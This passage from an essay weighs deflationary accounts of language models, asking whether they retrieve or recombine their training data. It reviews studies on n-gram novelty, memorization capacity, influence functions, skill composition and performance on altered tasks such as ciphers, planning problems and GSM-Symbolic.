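These ratios would mean little if the deflationist could pick the measure after seeing the answers. Suppose accuracy has nothing to do with distance, and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A deflationist whose measure fails may propose another. By Lakatos's standard, this is progress if the new measure predicts failures that the old one didn't and some of those failures occur on fresh questions.

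Calculating how far a question is from the training data generally requires access to that data, which only the developers have for most leading models. A test can sometimes guarantee this distance without measuring it, as ARC tries to do by giving each puzzle its own rule.

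## Can retrieval and recombination be checked against training data?

A few developers publish all the text they use to train their models. For those models, anyone with enough disk space can check whether an answer was in the training data. Researchers have searched the training text for pieces of a model's output, measured how much a model can memorize, and estimated how much each training document contributed to an answer. Others have trained small models on data they designed themselves, so they knew exactly what the models had not seen.

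### Searching the training text for a model's words

The simplest method is to split a model's output into overlapping runs of n tokens, called n-grams, and count how many never occur in the training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny corpus that contains only "hello" and "world". If each letter is a token, the output "lloyd" has one new letter out of five (y), two new pairs out of four (oy and yd), two new triples out of three, and two new runs of four out of two. Almost any text looks unoriginal in short runs and original in long ones, so the useful comparison is between the model's output and text written by people.

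Merrill and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models trained on a collection of 334 billion tokens called the Pile. They used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date as the human baseline, because a quarter of the Pile's own held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

| Length of run | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
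|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The claim that a model only retrieves exact text is therefore false of Pythia. But Pythia copies more than people do, since 7% of its ten-token runs appeared in the training data, compared with 2% of those in the human text. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard bits of code. One came from a licence notice that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

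Larger models copied more. Pythia also copied more when the researchers made it always choose the most likely next token, which reduced the share of new ten-token runs to 69%. So how much exact text a model retrieves depends partly on a setting its user can change.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a similar search into the website for the OLMo models, whose training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tool showed that one line of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the training data.

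This gives a deflationist little evidence of retrieval, because a model that could do the calculation itself would probably write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer.

Exact matching can also miss copying. *OLMoTrace* loses track of copied code once someone renames the variables, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), because each new name interrupts the match. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. They used an existing model to turn each passage into an embedding, and defined the novelty of an output y as its distance from the most similar passage d in the training data:

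novelty(y) = minimum over d of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

Here φ(y) is the embedding of y, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Davydov and colleagues compared the scores with those of new human text. When SmolLM, a family of small open models, continued a document that a person had begun, its text was about as close to the training data as human text was. When it started from nothing, its text was closer to the training data than human text was. Training it to follow instructions made its output more novel.

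This measure depends on the choice of embedding, much as geometric definitions of interpolation depend on the choice of representation. It also counts nonsense as novel, so Davydov and colleagues scored only the correct answers in their tests on mathematics and factual questions.

Researchers cannot repeat these checks on the leading commercial models because, as *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) notes, an accurate count requires a known training corpus. A web search is a poor substitute for the corpus, although Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used one to flag 13.8% of a sample of test questions as possibly leaked.

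### How much can a model memorize?

Another approach is to ask how much text would fit in a model's parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization in terms of compression. A passage can be encoded in fewer bits with a model that assigns it a high probability, so the number of bits saved measures how much information the model holds about the passage.

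Some of that saving comes from general knowledge. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored them. Morris and colleagues therefore subtract what a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language, could already predict:

memorized(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

H is the number of bits needed to encode the passage x with the help of whatever follows the bar.

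To find the maximum amount a model can memorize, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. As they added strings, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Merrill and colleagues assume that most tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of information even for the best available predictor. On that assumption, the model could memorize about 16 billion tokens, or 0.1% of its training text, if it memorized nothing else.

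The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not settled. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in a similar experiment. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because even if every parameter stored 32 bits of text, the most a standard 32-bit number can hold, the model would have room for less than 1% of its training text.

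A model of this kind therefore cannot be a Blockhead that stores everything it has read. It could still store passages that occur thousands of times, such as software licences. Like Freeborn's compression criterion, the capacity limit counts against retrieving exact text as a general explanation, but not against retrieving templates. The limit also does not apply to text that a system looks up with a search tool.

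Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it completed the passage exactly. With very small training sets, the models always did. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the model had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to generalization.

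A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data without having stored it, if the sentence is predictable. This weakens the common inference that a model must have retrieved any text it reproduces from its training data. But the evidence for this comes from data with all duplicates removed, and ordinary training data contain many. Retrieval is still the best explanation when a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage of a copyrighted book.

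### Which documents influenced an answer?

The most direct way to learn whether a document contributed to an answer would be to train the model again without it. That would be far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L measures how badly the model predicts document x. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how training on x would change the parameters. H now describes the curvature of the overall training loss, not a number of bits, and adjusts the size of that change. f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∇f shows how sensitive that logarithm is to each parameter. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. For large models, researchers have to approximate H.

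In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical reasoning questions, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For every question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

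| Answer found in the top 500 documents | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion-parameter model | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the sample.

The highly ranked documents often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, documents with a formula or code for calculating a slope were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly did not show this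 pattern.

Ruis and colleagues are right to describe the models' approach as "unlike retrieval" if retrieval means recalling answers. But one of the influential documents was a short JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), a very clear example of a solution template. A model that recalls this formula and fills in new numbers is doing what Chollet called fetching a program.

Relying on documents that show a procedure therefore counts as retrieval if "retrieval" includes templates, and a model that had learned what a slope is would also be expected to rely on them. Influence scores indicate which documents shaped the parameters, but not whether the model stored a fixed recipe or learned something more flexible. A problem altered so that the recipe fails could distinguish the two, but Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of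 the time.

Another reason for caution is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the most influential ones may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that a model would learn from rare documents how to subtract small numbers, and this seems right. For the larger model, influence was also slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what they might have expected. They say this may be noise.

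They did check that the scores track real effects by removing influential documents from a smaller set used for later training and training the model again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) adds some support of a different kind, since training first on the output of simple algorithms improved particular reasoning abilities.

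The result may well hold for simple mathematics in larger models, since it was clearer in the larger of the two models that Ruis and colleagues studied. It is less informative about models since trained on their own successful attempts at hard problems, because the study covered only the first stage of training.

### Counting combinations of skills

Recombination is harder to check by searching, but one can sometimes show by counting that a combination is probably new. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, made an argument of this kind. Suppose there are 1,000 basic language skills, such as using a metaphor or drawing a simple logical inference. The number of ways to choose five of them is

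(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

If a training corpus has 50 billion short passages, and each shows a different set of five skills, the corpus covers about 0.6% of the possible sets of five. A model that can handle 10% of the possible sets must therefore be able to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

This argument depends on how many skills a passage shows. A passage with ten skills contains 252 sets of five, so 50 billion such passages would contain 12.6 trillion sets, counting repeats, which is more than the number of possible sets. The count means little until someone measures how often the skills occur.

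*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) measured this. The test randomly picks k of 101 skills and one of 100 topics, then asks a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, showing all the skills. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling and include a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. It wrote as a duellist who claimed that victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground and would blame any defeat on uneven terrain. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

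GPT-4 received full marks on 94% of the questions with two skills and 36% of those with five. On a stricter version, which left out common skills and penalized answers that named the skills, it scored 12% with five skills and 8% with six.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of the five-skill combinations GPT-4 could have seen. In a public corpus, the remaining skills each occurred in at most 1.44% of passages on average, and the topics in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, and there are at most 50 billion passages, the share of combinations that occur anywhere is at most about

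0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 7%

Even if GPT-4 had succeeded on every combination in its training data, at least 5 percentage points of its 12% success rate would have come from new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of the combinations would have been in the training data, so nearly all of its successes would have been on new ones.

GPT-4's real training data were secret, however, and Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. If skills tend to occur in the same passages, the data could have contained more combinations than the assumption implies. GPT-4 also did the marking, although the researchers checked some of its marks. Even so, it seems unlikely that GPT-4 had seen most of the six-skill combinations it handled.

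Models can also get better at combining skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 14,000 short texts that showed one, two or three skills. They then tested it on skills that the training texts had shown only singly, never in combination. Its success rate at combining three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%. Training on single skills alone raised it only to 5%, so the improvement seems to have come from practice at combining skills. With five skills, the model still succeeded only 2% of the time.

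### Does a new combination refute recombination?

Yu and colleagues define going beyond a "stochastic parrot" as correctly combining skills and topics that did not appear together in the model's training data. By that definition, GPT-4 had probably done so by 2023. This counts against the claim that models retrieve whole combinations, but it can't refute the claim that they recombine, because recombination means joining familiar parts in new ways.

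Bender and colleagues described a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms. *Skill-Mix* allows fewer sentences than skills, so at least one sentence has to show more than one skill. A model usually can't do this by placing a stored metaphor next to a stored syllogism, because a single sentence about duelling has to be both. The parts that a successful model recombines must therefore be more abstract than strings of words.

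If the parts are abstract skills, the word "recombination" applies to human essayists too. The claim would still rule out success at a task that requires a skill found nowhere in the training data. It could also include a limit on how many skills a model can combine. Such a limit would fit GPT-4's falling scores, but further training can raise it.

### Does written reasoning survive new combinations?

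Researchers don't need to estimate what a model has seen if they create all of its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to test chain-of-thought reasoning. Their problems use two operations on strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the result of each.

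The model got every problem completely right when the pairs of operations came from the training data. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth. It had seen both operations, but it got only 0.01% of the problems completely right. When the test included an operation missing from the training data, it got none right.

In these experiments, the written steps often did not match the answers. On the missing pair, the model always wrote the right reasoning but almost never the right answer. A model trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the opposite order wrote the wrong reasoning and the right answer every time, which was possible because these two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that the models were copying patterns from their training data.

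This result matches a deflationary prediction. The models could not freely recombine the two operations, or they would have solved the missing pair. They also did badly on strings of a new length. After training on four-letter strings, they tended to add or drop letters to keep their written reasoning at its usual length.

But about 0.015% new data was enough for a model to learn an unseen combination quickly. Zhao, Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needs similar examples. It does, but retrieving those few examples cannot explain its success on all the others. The experiment also had very little variety, and training on only three pairs may not lead a model to treat the operations as separate parts.

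The researchers also derived a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small term

B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the two sets of data differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives an upper limit on error, so it allows failure but doesn't predict it. If the new problems have nothing in common with the old ones, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so it rules out no possible error.

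Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They saw similar declines when they further trained two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the same puzzles, so size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. However, they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure Δ for commercial models, whose training data are far more varied than a few operations on letters. The result is therefore better evidence that models can fail in this way than that the leading ones do.

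### Reversing what the model has learned

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied the effect of variety directly by training small models to complete patterns. The third item repeats the first in an ABA pattern and the second in an ABB pattern. Each prompt contains one complete example and the first two items of another, and the model has to supply the third.

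Suppose fruits always play role A in training and tools always play role B. After "apple, hammer, apple; pear, saw", the right answer is "pear". A model could learn the rule by comparing the items, or it could learn that a fruit in third place means "repeat the first item" and a tool there means "repeat the second". Both methods work on ordinary test questions.

Li and Webb then reversed the roles. After "hammer, apple, hammer; saw, pear", the rule gives "saw", whereas the learned association between tools and role B gives "pear". The reversal therefore distinguishes use of the rule from reliance on the association, which produce the same score on ordinary tests.

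Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed test when each token had appeared in only one role in training, but did well when the training roles were mixed. Models with much larger vocabularies passed in both cases. More variety seems to have made it easier to learn something that didn't depend on particular tokens.

The reversal can't catch every shortcut. A model that picked whichever item was the same kind of thing as the third item would also say "saw", without having learned the rule. Li and Webb ran another test that helps with this problem, in which they replaced a model's internal representation of role A with that of role B and measured how often its answer changed to the one the other rule would give. Models trained on two rules changed their answers this way 5% of the time with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly always with 500 or more. With the 100-token vocabulary,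 training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

As the share of tokens restricted to one role in training rose from none to all, the rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed near perfect throughout. A high score on questions like those in the training data therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a rule.

With much longer training, some of the models with small vocabularies also developed the rule-like mechanism, after they had learned to answer ordinary questions another way. The mechanism even appeared in a simpler kind of network without attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. This is further evidence that engineers don't have to build in the machinery for symbols.

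Li and Webb's results suggest why Zhao, Tan and colleagues found such complete failure. A model trained on three pairs of operations might learn each pair separately, whereas a model trained on hundreds of pairs might learn the operations themselves. Researchers could test this hypothesis by repeating the letter experiment with many more operations.

Large language models learn from far more varied data than either experiment used, and earlier work that Li and Webb build on found related mechanisms in these larger models. But the small models reproduced only some of those mechanisms, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how the process unfolds in large models trained on mixed data in several stages. If variety matters in the same way, a large model could have a general rule for common kinds of problem and rely on habits where its training examples were few or always alike. A deflationary account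 could then predict failure in those areas. Outsiders usually don't know which habits a commercial model has learned, so they have to guess which features of a familiar task to alter.

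## Do deflationary predictions hold when familiar tasks are altered?

If a model succeeds by relying on familiar patterns, its accuracy should fall when a task is given an unfamiliar form but keeps the same logic. Researchers can test this on commercial models without seeing the training data, because they usually only need to know which version of a task is more common. For example, alphabetical order is much more common than reverse alphabetical order, and a famous riddle is more common than a new one.

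People also do worse on strange-looking tasks, so a model's drop in accuracy on altered tasks supports a deflationary account only if it is larger than a competent reasoner's would be. If accuracy falls to zero, the model was probably only retrieving familiar cases, but if it falls from 95% to 90%, such retrieval cannot explain most of the model's success.

### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made the most carefully derived predictions of this kind. They started from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, and worked out what should follow for tasks that have nothing to do with probability. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for predicting each word from the ones before it.)

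One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. A model that predicts text will look for the most probable output given the coded message. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Only one sentence fits the message exactly, so a perfect decoder would give every other candidate a first factor of zero, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so several candidates remain possible and the model leans towards the more common ones.

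McCoy and colleagues predicted from this that models would decode ordinary sentences more accurately than odd ones. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of equal complexity, and that the probability of the input would matter less than the probability of the output.

To vary the probability, they took sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result to make it less likely still. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Some of GPT-4's results were:

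| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding the cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

The mistakes also fit the theory. One message used a shift of 12 places, which is far rarer online than a shift of 13. GPT-4 should have decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who miscounted letters would produce gibberish, but GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence. A lack of information about the letters doesn't explain the error, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 test words.

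Grzankowski and colleagues said that fragility follows from the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching, not from the fact that a model learned by predicting tokens. McCoy and colleagues partly answered this by deriving fragility from the training task. But their derivation also assumes that the model's estimates are imperfect, so a model with good enough estimates could learn in the same way and not be fragile.

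They were also careful to predict only that one task will be harder for a model than another, never that a model cannot do it. A model that gets both versions right every time doesn't refute these predictions, and they deliberately chose tasks hard enough to cause mistakes. The predictions are testable because they would be wrong if a model made mistakes equally often on probable and improbable answers, but they don't indicate how often a model will fail.

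In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason through problems before answering. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had done on the most probable, but its gap was wider, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

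But the difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. A gap between shifts of 13 and 12 also returned on the cipher when the answers were less probable.

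Making the tasks harder was not an ad hoc change, because the 2023 paper had already said that the effects would appear only where models make mistakes. The harder tasks could also have shown no gap. McCoy and colleagues wrote that o1 should do well because OpenAI had trained it to reason, and should still be sensitive to probability because it had probably also learned to predict text. This explanation is looser, since almost any mixture of improvement and sensitivity would fit it. To make a risky prediction about the next model, they would have to specify how much of the gap should remain.

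### Planning problems with the names changed

Kambhampati made the bolder prediction that if models only do approximate retrieval, their accuracy should collapse when the names in a planning problem change. GPT-4's accuracy did collapse. *PlanBench* (2022), his group's collection of planning tests, includes problems in which the names are replaced with either misleading words or random strings of letters and digits.

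Early models' planning performance did collapse when names were changed, although they had not been good planners to begin with. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives results for three models from the time of GPT-3. When the names were misleading and the task was to find the shortest plan, the best model solved 8 of 600 problems. With random names, the best score was 4 out of 600.

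The next generation of models provided better evidence. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the original block-stacking problems from Blocks World, the best score among ordinary language models. On the renamed problems, these models did about as badly as earlier ones had when the test first came out. If language models had been learning to plan, some of the improvement on the original problems should have carried over. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval account predicts that it wouldn't, so the result favours his account.

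Then the group tested o1-preview and published the scores in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024):

| Version of the 600 problems | Earlier language models | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | Up to 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Misleading names | A few percent at most | 52.8% |
| Random names | 0% | 37.3% |

A second type of problem, about delivering packages by truck and plane, gave a similar result. The model solved 94% of the original problems and 52% of the renamed ones.

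These scores are hard for either side to explain. If o1 could only retrieve plans for familiar-looking problems, it should not have solved about 224 problems written in random strings. But the new names lowered its score by up to 60 points, and they should have made no difference if it planned as planning software does. The group describes o1 as a "large reasoning model", so the group can still claim that ordinary language models cannot plan. Like the exception Chollet made for o3, this revision is reasonable as long as it comes with new predictions, such as which planning problems a reasoning model will still fail.

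Random names were harder for o1 than misleading ones, which suggests that distraction by misleading words was not its only difficulty. Random names may have been harder to keep track of, or o1's training data may have included some of the problems with misleading names, which had been public for two years.

"LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?" suggests a good way to separate such explanations, which is to give the model a dictionary that translates the new names back into the old ones. A model that can combine steps of reasoning could translate the problem and then solve it, so most of the gap in performance should disappear. If the model still fails with the dictionary, the strange names can't explain the failure.

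The o1 scores are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the best current models. But researchers still use the method. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) includes a version of Blocks World with misleading names among its tests.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

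| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models of the time could not reason logically and were instead trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their paper popularized the prediction that superficial changes to a problem would lower scores, but its own results contradicted that prediction for the best models. With new names and numbers, GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.1 points and o1-mini's rose by 1.5 points.

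Even the drops in smaller models are less certain than they look, because there were only 100 original problems. If a model has a true accuracy of p, the standard error of its score on 100 independent problems is

√(p(1 − p) / 100)

Chance alone typically shifts the score of a model that gets 87% by about 3.4 points, so a drop of three points could easily be luck, while a drop of eight is probably real. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most of the drops were statistically significant on the test they chose, but acknowledged that the drops would not be significant on a different test that other researchers had recommended.

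Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for 50 variants sharing one template. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range was not significantly greater. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The test relied on the assumption that both versions were equally hard, but larger numbers make sums harder for people as well.

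The original conclusion still has some support. A drop that isn't statistically significant may be real, and Długosz and colleagues could explain the results of two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, only by patterns learned in training. Phi-2's drop, however, vanished when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the new problems but not calculate the answers. All of these models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and even they failed for different reasons, so a general claim about how "language models" do arithmetic seems too crude.

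Random names and numbers might also miss a model's weak points. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched the templates for the versions that were hardest for each model, and got drops up to five times larger than with random versions. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. Such a search can find failures before users do, but it will find mistakes in anything that sometimes makes them, including a person, so the larger drops are weak evidence about how the models work.

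Mondorf and colleagues also tested the deflationary prediction more directly. If a model relies on familiar wording, it should do worse on questions to which it assigns a low probability. They compared pairs of questions, one that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got right and one that it got wrong. The less probable question was the one it got wrong in 49% to 54% of pairs, depending on the type of problem, which is about chance. An answer that departed from the model's correct answers to other versions of the problem was a much better sign of error. That measure identified the wrong answer up to 80% of the time, but it can be calculated only after the model has answered.

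Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more than changing the numbers did. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause often didn't help.

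This result is the paper's best evidence for a deflationary account. The models behaved as if they had learned that every number in a school problem is there to be used. But pupils learn that too, because it is nearly always true. How much the result favours the deflationary account depends on how many pupils would also subtract the small kiwis.

### Rules for invented languages

Altering a familiar task always leaves some of it familiar. In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont tried to avoid this by inventing the tasks. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, they described the rules of made-up languages to several models and asked them to write or translate text, without showing them any examples of the output. They designed the rules so that the correct output would go against common patterns in ordinary text.

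They targeted what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that relatively superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur near each other, can explain everything a model does. If that is true, a model should be unable to follow a rule whose correct results look like nothing in its training data.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested five models, counting the same Qwen model with and without written reasoning as two. The others were GPT-4o, OLMo and a version of Llama trained only to predict text. They collected 50 outputs per model for each of seven rules. They also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

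Three of the tasks involved writing a story of about 20 sentences. In one, the model simply wrote in English. In another, the researchers listed some letter pairs that are very rare in English, but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the third, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the output, after the researchers removed extra material such as explanations in English.

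| Model | Ordinary story | English story, rare pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

The models used the unusual letters from the prompt mainly when the instructions told them to. If they had only been echoing those letters, the last two columns would be similar. The exception was Llama, which used almost no rare pairs in any condition, and the difference between its last two conditions could have been chance.

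Two more rules required the model to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that appear close together usually have related meanings. When the instructions stressed that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, the two verbs became less similar in meaning in every model. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, so following one part of the rule more closely may have made another part harder.

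The last two rules were translation tasks with answer keys. One task had about 15 requirements. For instance, "-qw" marked the past tense in one invented language and the future tense in the other, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. On this task, every model's output was closer to the right answer than random strings were.

The harder translation task required an answer made mostly of digits and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

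Beating a random string is not impressive, but Qwen with reasoning also produced some translations that matched the answer key exactly. It is very unlikely to have met so many unfamiliar requirements by luck or by copying common sequences of symbols. The strong hypothesis is therefore false for at least one model, and the stories are evidence against it for GPT-4o and OLMo too.

It is less clear who believes the strong hypothesis, which is close to the Markovian version of the stochastic parrot claim. Probably none of the critics in 2021 held that version, though Zimmerman and colleagues say that people often take "stochastic parrot" to imply something like it. They also rightly concede that, if patterns at any level of abstraction count, "essentially everything discussed in this paper can be described as pattern matching". This experiment can't refute a critic who says that Qwen matched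 the abstract pattern of a translation rule, but that critic no longer disputes anything the experiment found.

A more moderate deflationary account, on which models can follow abstract rules but depend heavily on familiar forms, does fairly well here, since scores fell sharply when familiar letters and punctuation were no longer available. But the harder translation task also had about two more requirements, and most people would find it harder to write in digits and punctuation marks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of the models was among the leading ones of late 2026, so it is unclear how far this weakness persists.

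### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested the leading models of late 2026 to measure how reliably they handle easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 questions of the kind that make people laugh when a model gets them wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but keep the logic.

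Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. The weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

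This could look like the fragility that deflationists predict, since the best models could solve something in every group but often slipped on a small variation. Much of the gap is just arithmetic, however. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its mistakes were all independent, the chance of 16 correct answers would be

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

If it instead got each question either always right or always wrong, only the four different questions would matter, and the chance would be

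0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

The actual average of 86% lies between these figures. Any system that is right 97% of the time would show a similar gap, whether it retrieves its answers or reasons its way to them.

People would show a gap too. Individual testers, working without calculators or other aids, got 91% of the original questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right 22% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people also tend to repeat their mistakes. However, Kelly and colleagues tested each person only once and only on the original questions. Defenders of the models can also argue that the remaining errors are failures of performance, not competence, since the five best models solved at least one question in every group.

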